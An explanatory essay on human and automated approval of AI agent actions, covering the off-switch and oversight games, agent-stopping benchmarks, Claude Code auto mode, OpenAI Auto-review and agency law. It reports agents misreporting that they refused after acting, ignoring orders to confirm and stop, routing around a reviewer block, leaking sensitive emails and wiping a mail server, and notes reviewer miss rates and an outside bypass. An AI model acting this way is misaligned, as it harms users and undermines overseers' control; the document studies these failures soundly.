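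An agent can notice problems that a fixed rule would miss. Suppose the web shop's owner wants to email customers with open orders, and the agent's database query returns all 4,000 customers when last month it returned 300. A rule about emails would treat this one like any other, but a good agent would see the jump and ask. It would also tell the owner what looks wrong, which would make her more likely to catch the mistake than a routine request would.

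The drawback is that the agent decides when to ask using the same judgement that human approval is supposed to check. If the agent has misread the database and sees nothing odd about 4,000 recipients, it will send the email without asking.

### Asking what the user wants and asking permission

An agent can stop to ask what the user wants ("By 'last season', do you mean spring or summer?") or to ask permission for something it already plans to do ("May I delete these 300 records?"). Even when the user's request is clear, the agent may still need permission for an action that is hard to undo, such as a deletion.

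Clarifying questions and requests for permission can't replace each other. If the agent asks which season's records to delete and the owner answers "spring", it may still write a command that deletes the summer records. If it asks only for permission to delete 300 records, she may say yes while thinking of a different season.

The harness can enforce requests for permission because it can detect an action such as a deletion and hold it for approval. Clarifying questions have to come from the agent, since the harness can't detect a misunderstanding. These questions are probably also harder to answer without thinking, because a user can't just say "yes" when asked to choose between, for example, spring and summer.

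### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when an agent gains by letting a human stop it. A robot has an action in mind and three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- tell the human what it intends and wait, so that she can allow the action or switch the robot off
- switch itself off.

The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching the robot off is worth zero. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about *U*.

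Suppose the shop's agent has drafted an email that is worth $100 to the owner if she wants it and costs her $200 if she doesn't. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants it. Sending it without asking is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $200 = $40 on average. If the agent asks and the owner always answers correctly, the email goes out only when she wants it, which is worth 0.8 × $100 = $80 on average. Asking is therefore worth $40 more to her, even though the agent was already fairly sure.

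Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than acting without asking or switching itself off. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, because her answer gives the robot information about *U*, the action's value to her. If she answered "yes" or "no" at random, asking could never beat the better of the other two options.

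The table shows how much the agent gains by asking, compared with its best option without asking, when the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer.

| Chance that she wants the email | Best option without asking | Gain if she is never wrong | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Don't send ($0) | $50 | $35 | $5 |
| 80% | Send ($40) | $40 | $28 | $4 |
| 95% | Send ($85) | $10 | −$0.50 | −$21.50 |
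| 99% | Send ($97) | $2 | −$8.10 | −$28.30 |

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain and the owner less reliable, and it eventually turns negative. The one-action rule gives the same figures if requests carry no penalty. But here the robot, rather than an operator, decides whether to ask, and it can also disable its off switch. A robot that is confident in its own judgment and considers the owner unreliable therefore has a reason to avoid oversight, even if its only goal is to benefit her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

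Real reviewers may be unreliable enough for this to matter. Suppose the owner catches 13.6% of unwanted emails, the same rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands, and wrongly refuses 3% of wanted ones. When the agent is 80% sure an email is wanted, the gain from asking falls from $40 to about $3, and at 95% the agent does better not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more optimistic model of human error, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. That model doesn't fit the testers well, since the commands they approved were clearly dangerous.

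An overconfident agent will also ask too rarely. If there is an 80% chance that the owner wants the email but the agent estimates 99%, it will calculate the gain from asking as $2 when it is really $40. If a request costs $5, the agent won't ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found models overconfident in about two thirds of the cases they compared, so asking too rarely could be common.

### The Oversight Game

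Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend this single decision to a whole task. They leave an existing agent unchanged and add a control layer. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the control layer chooses *play* (go ahead) or *ask* (defer to the human). At the same time, the human chooses *trust* or *oversee*.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action runs | Proposed action runs |
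| Agent asks | Proposed action runs | Human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human chooses without waiting for the agent's move because, in practice, she can't monitor every step and has to decide how closely to watch. If she approves everything without reading it, she is choosing *trust*, and the agent's requests have no effect.

Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if an agent switches from asking to acting at one step because it benefits from doing so, the switch can't harm the human, provided two conditions hold.

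One condition is that the game is a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, both sides share a single quantity, the potential, and whenever one side changes its behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does. Each side's payoff is therefore the potential plus a term of its own that depends only on what the other side does.

The other condition, *ask-burden*, requires that the private part of the human's payoff not fall when the agent asks less. This rules out a human who benefits simply from being asked.

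To prove this, suppose the agent gains 3 by acting without asking. The private part of its payoff depends only on the human's behaviour, which hasn't changed, so the potential must have risen by 3. The human therefore also gains 3, plus any change in the private part of her payoff. If she gains 1 from not being interrupted, her total gain is 4. But if she keeps track of her shop by answering requests, and missing this one lowers her private part by 5, she loses 2 overall, a case the ask-burden condition excludes.

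The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same payoff. Overman and Bayati use a shared score with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They also show that if the agent and the human can work together safely, there is a safe arrangement with the least possible oversight, so neither side can reduce it alone without making the arrangement unsafe.

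The researchers first tested the idea in a simple grid. After an agent learned an efficient route to a goal, they put lava in three places along it. When the agent asked and the simulated human oversaw, the human chose a random move that avoided the lava. At the start of training, both sides intervened in about half of the steps, and the agent entered lava in roughly 15% of trial runs. By the end, it never entered lava, and both sides intervened in 28% of steps.

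The second test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles email, payments and similar services. In one, a user is hosting a party from 8 p.m. and wants the assistant to open a smart lock for everyone invited by email. The user doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when the guests' access should end. Asking only at those two points has an expected score of about +21, compared with −32 for never asking and −18 for always asking.

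Overman and Bayati trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model to play the agent and another to play the human. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. Early in training, it had asked at around 85% of risky steps and 40–50% of safe ones, so it improved mostly by making fewer needless requests. In the web shop, 195 calls stay inside the project, so at a 3.9% rate the owner would get about eight needless requests alongside the five about outside calls.

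### How realistic the conditions are

The theorem's conditions are easiest to meet when the agent and the human have the same payoff, but the theorem is least informative in that case because whatever helps one helps the other by definition. The difficult case is an agent whose aims differ from the owner's, such as the one with a sales target that favours large discounts.

Overman and Bayati offer a version without a shared payoff, in which the human can correct the agent only by shutting it down. But it requires her to value the outcome of each proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. That condition fails for the kind of action she needs protection from, such as a discount that the agent favours and the owner would reject.

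They also relax the conditions. If the two payoffs never differ by more than some amount, the human gains whenever the agent gains more than twice that amount. In another version, each side's payoff at every step is a shared part plus a private part of at most *κ*, and the human can lose no more than 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much later steps count. With *κ* = $1 and *γ* = 0.99, the limit is $400, a fairly weak guarantee for an agent that takes many steps.

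The theorem also holds the owner's behaviour fixed. If she pays less attention because the agent rarely asks, she could end up worse off in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

The shared score also requires a list of the unsafe actions in every situation, and an operator who had that list could have the harness block those actions instead. But labelled examples may be enough in practice, since the trained models also did well on 30 scenarios held back from training.

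The experiments were much easier than real work. The "human" was a language model that doesn't get tired, and its oversight at a risky step always prevented the harm. The agent's prompt told it to ask when a task was ambiguous, risky or irreversible, and the problem was sometimes stated in the description of a step. In the party scenario, for example, the description included the fact that the user had given no end time, which a real agent would have to notice itself.

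Risky steps in the tool tasks also went wrong at least 70% of the time without oversight. With a penalty of 40 for a mistake and penalties totaling 6 for asking and overseeing, asking is worthwhile whenever the risk of a mistake is above 15%. The shop's agent would have to detect much smaller risks, such as a 2% chance that an email is unwanted. Overman and Bayati say that tests with real people are still needed.

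Finally, the human can't override an agent that chooses *play*. Overman and Bayati imposed this restriction to study what makes an agent ask voluntarily. An operator doesn't have to accept it, because the harness can hold an email whether or not the agent asks.

### When Claude Code stops itself

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study has some data on how often a deployed agent stops voluntarily. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its own stops also rose faster with complexity than interruptions by users did. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns by why the agent had stopped, and the most common reasons were:

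| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

When Claude Code stops itself, it is usually to ask for information or a preference. Only about one stop in nine is a request for permission.

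Anthropic takes the rise with complexity as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but an agent with no such sense could produce the same pattern. An agent that stops to ask at random after 1% of its tool calls will stop at least once in 18% of tasks with 20 calls and in 39% of tasks with 50 calls. If the harder tasks are the longer ones, it will seem to ask about twice as often on them.

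The figures also leave out the times when Claude should have stopped and didn't. An agent could ask sensible questions about page layout and still email the wrong 4,000 people without asking first. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before acting, may affect the numbers. It also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so some of these questions may reflect a learned habit more than real doubt.

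To find out whether an agent stops at the right moments, a tester has to know in advance when it should.

### Testing whether agents stop when they should

Several groups published such tests in 2026. *When and What to Ask* (2026) covers clarifying questions. A simulated user withholds some of the information the model needs and reveals only what the model explicitly asks for.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), each task is missing three to five pieces of information, which the agent discovers only as it works. The score, Ask-F1, combines the share of these gaps that the agent asks about with the share of its questions that were needed. If an agent asks 20 questions to cover all four gaps in a task, only 20% of its questions were needed, so it scores 33%. An agent that asks four questions and covers three of the gaps scores 75%. A model trained on a version of this score improved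 on both measures and completed more tasks.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that guesses gets at most a quarter of them right.

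The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but held back in only 59.1% of those where they shouldn't.

They were worst at noticing conflicting evidence, getting 28% of pairs right, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed. This is a bad sign for the email with 4,000 recipients, where the agent has to notice that the list doesn't match the request. In tasks where the problem became visible only during the work, the agent had already seen the evidence in 74% of the failures but carried on.

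The models also did not seem to take the stakes into account. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only required a report. Several tasks went wrong because the agent acted too early. When asked to cancel a flight and book another, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

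In 17.8% of the runs where they should have held back, the agents did not take the harmful action but never told the user there was a problem. In 2.6%, they went ahead and then claimed to have refused. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this happened in roughly one in ten runs on tasks that involved changing something. An owner who wants to know whether the agent held back should therefore check the harness's log rather than rely on the agent's account.

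These results may not carry over exactly to everyday work. Half of the tasks called for holding back, far more than usual. Liu and colleagues also used software to generate the tasks, although human checkers judged 94–98% of a sample to be well designed. Newer models may also do better, but not necessarily. Later Claude and Gemini models held back correctly more often than earlier ones, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back.

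For a rough comparison with a fixed rule, suppose the shop's agent notices 59% of its bad emails and asks the owner about them. If she catches half of those, about 70% of the bad emails still go out. If the harness makes the agent ask about every email and she again catches half of the bad ones, 50% go out. To match that when the agent decides when to ask, she would have to catch 85% of the bad emails it asks about. She might manage that, because the agent would tell her what looked wrong.

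### Instructions and enforced limits

Telling an agent to ask does not guarantee that it will. Yan mentions an AI safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after being told to stop.

Her instruction, like a rule in an instruction file, was only a request to the model, and so was the order to stop.

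An enforced limit applies whether or not the model follows instructions. Yan's software for applying standing rules, for example, sits between the agent and the services it uses, and forwards each tool call, holds it for the user, or blocks it. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest, and if it can't reliably determine what a tool does, it asks the user. With an "ask" rule for deletions, it would probably have held the agent's first attempt to delete a message until the researcher answered. To be sure of stopping an agent, the user likewise needs a control that cancels the call itself, like the keypress in Claude Code.

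But a limit can be too broad. Yan's software classifies tools by what they can do in general, not by what a particular call will do, so it would request approval separately for each old newsletter in an inbox clean-up. After a few hundred requests, the researcher might well have switched it off. It would have been better to let the agent move messages to a trash folder without approval but give it no way to empty the folder.

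Telling the agent to ask is still useful, because it can cover situations that nobody thought to write a rule for. The web shop's owner could have the harness hold all five outside calls for approval and also tell the agent to ask whenever something looks wrong. The agent could then ask about a strange edit as well, but it could not skip the approval request for the bulk email.

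## Software that reviews actions in the human's place

An operator who can't rely on people to read every request can have a second AI model answer most of them. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's reviewer refused 89% of the planted dangerous commands that the company's paid testers mostly approved. But automated reviewers also make mistakes, and nobody checks most of their decisions. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code.

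### How auto mode decides

Auto mode handles tool calls in three ways, as Anthropic explained in March 2026:

- Reads, searches and other calls that can't change anything run without review, as do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because version control lets the user inspect and undo them.
- Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

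In the web shop, the reviewer would judge only the five outside calls. Auto mode also ignores any rule that allows all Python or Node.js programs, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands run without review.

The reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. For example, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster and picks the job with the most similar name. The reviewer should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to someone else. The reviewer also has more than twenty default rules against actions such as permanently destroying data, sending internal data outside the company, and deploying to a live system. Users can add rules, make exceptions, and list the servers and services they trust.

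The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text in a file or web page doesn't reach the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results also made the reviewer worse at detecting overreach.

This restriction means the reviewer can miss mistakes. If a database query returns 4,000 customers when the shop's owner expects 300, the reviewer can't detect the difference unless the email call itself lists the recipients. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts directly, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

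When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method rather than work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and the user could choose the next step. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the human. If there is nobody to ask, it ends the run.

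### The March 2026 results

The reviewer first runs a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, then a slower check that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
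| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes nearly all the false refusals but lets more overreach through. Over 200 calls, it would cut false refusals from 17 (8.5%), close to the 20 that bring the human back, to less than one (0.4%). For the shop's bulk email (*p* = 2%, *L* = $5,000), it adds $10.40 of expected loss but makes a false refusal 8.1 percentage points less likely, so it is worth using if wrongly blocking a wanted email costs more than about $130. These rates come from programming work, though, and could be quite different for emails.

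The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so they leave out overreach that both missed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code, the reviewer can treat the request as permission. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action before. In the shop, it could treat "tell customers about the autumn range" as permission to email people who have unsubscribed. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions and found no fix that was worth its side effects.

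An attentive human has an advantage here because she wrote the instruction and knows what she meant. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully, but considers it a substantial improvement for those who would otherwise skip approval altogether.

The reviewer gives much less protection when the user's instruction is wrong. *Ajar* (2026) tested several defences for agents and found that auto mode allowed every call that the researchers had requested in the user's message. If the shop's owner writes "email everyone" when she means only customers with open orders, the reviewer will probably allow the email.

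### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic later compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point harm scale, 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a live database.

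Harm at least that severe, and not explicitly requested by the user, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it flagged in each mode. The shares could differ even if the same number of sessions in each mode caused serious harm. For example, 63 such sessions would be 6.3% of 1,000 flagged manual sessions but 2.4% of 2,625 flagged auto mode sessions. The safety systems could flag more sessions in auto mode if they also flag those in which the reviewer blocked something.

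People also chose their own mode at the time. Those who worked on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse. But auto mode sessions may have been longer and given the agent more chances to do damage.

The grading could also favour auto mode. The reviewer's typical mistake is inferring more permission than the user's words gave. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will count some of the reviewer's misses as actions the user requested and leave them out of the 2.4%.

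The comparison is still some evidence that auto mode does no worse than manual approval as people use it, which includes clicking through requests and writing broad rules. It is little evidence of how auto mode compares with careful approval. It comes from the vendor, and outsiders can't check it without access to the sessions.

### From option to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview that Team customers could switch on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the reviewer might miss risky actions when the user's intent was unclear, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

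On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. The change took effect on 14 August (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in, so their administrators could review the change. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file can't switch auto mode on, so downloading someone else's code doesn't change who reviews the agent's actions.

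On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It says it tested auto mode internally and with outside firms before the August change and used the findings across its products, but its published figures cover only Claude Code. Those figures may not apply to the other apps, because a programmer can usually undo an edit through version control, while someone using another app may have no saved copy.

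### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox and by default needs approval to use the network or to change files outside its workspace. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature keeps these limits and only changes who answers requests to go beyond them, from the user to a separate agent.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Overall, OpenAI says that Codex stops for a human about 200 times less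 often than before.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. The catch rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83%, which comes from real cases. The approval rate is higher than the 97% among Claude Code's users, though most of the requests in both sets were probably harmless.

Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent could delete a project's source files inside it without review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look harmless. They don't consider Auto-review a guarantee of security.

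### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for maintaining software systems. Each makes the user's goal clear but leaves open exactly what the agent may touch or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

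One reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing the file that records the state of the system. Auto mode allows such edits because the user can undo them, but an edit may take effect before anyone undoes it. If a live shop reads its prices from a project file, editing that file immediately changes what customers pay.

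The reviewer also did poorly on the 160 actions that it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these requests a block gave the user no useful information.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose and ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous requests. The result fits Anthropic's account of the typical miss, since it is hardest to tell what the user has authorised when the wording is vague. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then, so the current version may do better.

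In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues later compared auto mode with their own system, Caper. Caper runs each command in a sandbox, records what the command did, and shows the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. One set of 682 tasks contained traps such as injected instructions or a careless way of doing what the user asked. In another 102 tasks, the user told the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file.

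| Approval | Harm, 682 tasks | Completed safely | Harm, 102 hidden-harm tasks | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% |

Auto mode reduced harm only modestly in both sets, and the agent completed fewer tasks safely. These results don't show how well auto mode works with Anthropic's own models, because the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer was GPT-5.6 Luna. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, which may explain part of the gap.

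Auto mode and Caper can be compared more directly, because the agent, the reviewing model and the surrounding software were the same. In one task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a compiled tool that also overwrote a source file. Auto mode allowed the command, which the user had requested. Caper's report showed the overwritten file, the reviewer refused the command, and the agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself.

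So software reviewers, like human ones, do much better when they can see an action's effects. Caper's developers also built the hidden-harm tasks, which suit Caper well, but it had an advantage on the other set of tasks too. Like YoloFS, Caper helps little with the shop's bulk email.

Sometimes a reviewing model gives no usable answer. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether reviewing models respect the permissions users have given, one model returned an invalid answer on 67 of 160 inputs. An operator has to decide in advance whether a failed review counts as approval or refusal. For a bulk email, refusal is safer, but the operator should record the failure separately so that it isn't mistaken for a judgement about the email.

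### Willison's objections

In March, Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against malicious instructions, because a model may not give the same answer every time. He wants coding agents to run instead in a sandbox, where fixed rules restrict their access to files and the network. He also noted that auto mode's default rules let an agent install the packages a project already lists, so they don't protect against a listed package that someone has tampered with.

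Anthropic's staff replied mainly by comparing the reviewer with people. At a conference in the summer, they told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Cat Wu of Anthropic added that, for the main categories of risk, the danger was far lower than with an average human reviewer. The reviewer stopped most or all attacks in adversarial tests that Anthropic commissioned, but Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an outside researcher got past it.

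Willison pointed out in August that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so the reply only partly answers the objection. He would instead keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, so that a missed command matters less.

A sandbox can block all of the shop agent's emails, but it can't block only the unwanted ones. Anthropic also considers sandboxes laborious because the user has to configure each new capability. A sandbox and a reviewer can work together, as they do in Codex. The shop's owner could use a sandbox to block access to whatever the agent never needs, such as payment records, and a reviewer to check actions that are sometimes right.

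### What is left for the human

With an automated reviewer, people mostly set boundaries, handle exceptions and check finished work. The boundaries are the trusted services, the extra rules and the actions that the reviewer must never approve. Anthropic includes sending code or secrets outside the company among the actions that must never be approved. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

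Exceptions are rare. In OpenAI's example, 10,000 actions led to three requests, so people could read each one properly. But someone who answers three requests a week hasn't been following the work and may need several minutes to understand each one.

The way auto mode returns control to people is also slightly worrying. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code sends the agent's next requests to a person, and people approve 97% of requests. The agent may then get permission for something very similar to what the reviewer just blocked. The person should at least see the three blocked actions and why the reviewer blocked them before answering.

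Some actions still go to a human by design. Anthropic introduced Claude Duet, an assistant for professionals and small businesses that can make purchases, on the day it announced the extension of auto mode (CNA, *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*). Anthropic designed it to get the user's approval for messages, payments, signatures and deletions (ETV Bharat, *Claude Duet*, 2026). For the web shop, that would mean asking about the emails and deletions but not the edits, much as under the one-action rule.

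### Who answers for a wrong approval

Responsibility is harder to assign when an automated reviewer, rather than an identifiable person, approves a command that deletes the order records. The vendor built the reviewer and accepted its error rate, the operator gave the agent access to the records, and the user wrote the instruction.

In the blog post *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, the developer Vonk (2026) recalls that when he chose to turn on auto mode, any damage was his own responsibility. He sees the default differently, because it also applies to people who never thought about it.

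A user who ignores Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes changes is partly to blame for damage to a live database. But Anthropic knows that the reviewing software tends to infer too much permission from vague instructions, and ordinary users can hardly be expected to know this or to word every request with it in mind.

It seems fairest to assign responsibility according to what each party could have changed. The vendor would be responsible if the reviewer approved an action that contradicts a clear instruction, and the operator would be responsible for giving the agent access it didn't need. Responsibility is harder to assign when instructions are vague, because the user could have been clearer and the vendor could have made the reviewer stricter, though that would cause more false refusals.

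Manual approval did not really solve this problem either. It recorded who approved an action, but if that person would have caught only one dangerous command in seven, the record is little help in identifying who could have prevented the damage. A company that uses an automated reviewer can still make a named person responsible for the reviewer's settings, and log what it allowed and under which rule. That person can't check every action, but can tighten a rule after a wrong approval, which someone clicking through requests usually has no time to do.

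## How delegating to a learned system differs from delegating to a person

Economists and political scientists built their models of discretion and supervision around people who work for other people. An AI agent is a learned system, so its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It lacks some of the features that make it possible to supervise people, although a few parts of supervision become easier.

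In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) tests how well the economic theory of delegation and the common law of agency apply to AI agents. The latter is the set of rules courts have developed for people who act on someone else's behalf. Kolt finds that the problems both describe carry over much better than the remedies do. The table lists six assumptions about the agent that these remedies rely on.

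| Assumption | A person | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Has interests of its own | Yes, such as pay, leisure and career | Uncertain, but its behaviour can still lean away from the principal's aims |
| Responds to pay and punishment | Usually | Not directly, though the companies behind it do |
| Has something to lose in court | Yes | No |
| Shares the principal's background norms | Largely | Partly, and unreliably |
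| Works at human speed | Yes | No, and many copies can run at once |
| Answers to one principal for one mandate | Usually | Several companies and the user all shape what it does |

### Interests and pay

A shop manager who sets discounts too high may be trying to earn a sales bonus. The owner can often guess the direction of his bias by considering what he stands to gain. That helps her apply the ally principle, under which an agent gets more discretion when his aims are closer to hers.

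She can't do this with an AI agent. According to Kolt, evidence that current agents pursue interests of their own is limited but growing. But an agent can be biased without gaining anything itself, because its provider's interests may have shaped it. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites tests by Addison Wu's group in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If the web shop's agent proposes a costly mailing service, the approval request won't show whether a sponsor influenced the choice.

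Employers use pay to help align a human agent's interests with their own. A manager who receives a share of the profits loses money when he discounts too much. The same offer would not influence software that doesn't value money. A developer could perhaps train an agent to value its own funds, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Similarly, an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

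This matters less for permission boundaries than for most of delegation theory, because Holmström's model already assumes that the principal can't use money. The developer can also retrain the agent to change how it behaves, an option no employer has. The shop's owner can only write instructions, set limits and choose another product.

Kolt also objects that incentives often address the wrong problem. An AI agent that does harm may have lacked the ability to do the task rather than the motivation, particularly if the task was unlike anything in its training data. A bonus wouldn't help, and a permission boundary would help only in part. A 21% cap on discounts restrains an agent that always leans towards large ones, but it doesn't stop an agent from misreading the sales records and setting 5% where 20% was right. Kolt acknowledges that human employees can also be honestly incompetent, so this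 is a difference of degree.

### Liability

Kolt lists three ways to enforce an agent's duties: ending the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. The owner can still end the relationship, though this may be expensive if her shop has come to depend on the agent. The other two have little effect on software that has no money, career or reputation to lose.

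Cheong and colleagues explain why this gap is so large. Agency law penalizes disloyalty rather than assuming that people are loyal, so human agents have a self-interested reason to fulfill their duties. The law can't use self-interest in this way to enforce an AI agent's duties.

Holding the companies behind the agent liable instead can be difficult, because a single product may involve data vendors, a company that trained the model, another that hosts it, and a developer who built the software around it. Without internal logs, an outsider often can't tell whether harm came from careless testing, a risk that somebody knowingly accepted, or a reasonable compromise between two dangers.

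Courts make employers pay for harm that employees cause within the scope of their employment. Some scholars want to extend this rule to AI providers. Cheong and colleagues think it is poorly suited to AI, because courts decide what falls within that scope partly by asking whether the employee was serving personal purposes. For example, courts have treated drunkenness as within the scope of employment for sailors but not for truck drivers. Software doesn't drink or run private errands, so these tests are of little use to a judge. They suggest strict liability for defined kinds of harm, and presumptions against whichever party controls the evidence.

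The gap is probably smaller than it first appears, because companies respond to lawsuits and bad publicity, and they can retrain their models. A corporation can't go to prison either, as Kolt notes, but the law has long dealt with corporations. This deterrence works slowly, though. A human contractor who fears a lawsuit may check the recipient list tonight, whereas a lawsuit against a provider can at best change a later version of the model.

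Weaker liability also makes approval more valuable. Suppose the owner could recover 60% of the $5,000 loss from a human contractor who sent a bad email. She would then lose $2,000, and with *p* = 2% and *d* = 0.5, an approval request would avoid $20 of expected loss. If she can recover nothing when an AI agent makes the same mistake, the request avoids $50.

### Background norms

No instruction is complete. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't say which website to use, what to sell, whom to sell it to or which kinds of marketing are acceptable.

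US agency law requires a person acting as an agent to interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal would want, and sometimes to ask for clarification. This works because the agent and the principal share many expectations. For example, an employer doesn't need to tell a new employee not to wipe the company's mail server just to delete one message.

An AI agent did that in an experiment by Natalie Shapira's group, which Cheong and colleagues cite. Another agent disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other sensitive information after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. In a third case, the agent recognised that it should consult its owner about an outsider's request, but complied without doing so.

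That third case is the most worrying for approval. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have probably picked up most everyday norms. This agent could state the relevant norm but didn't act on it. So even if an agent gives sensible answers about when it should ask for approval, an operator can't conclude that it will ask.

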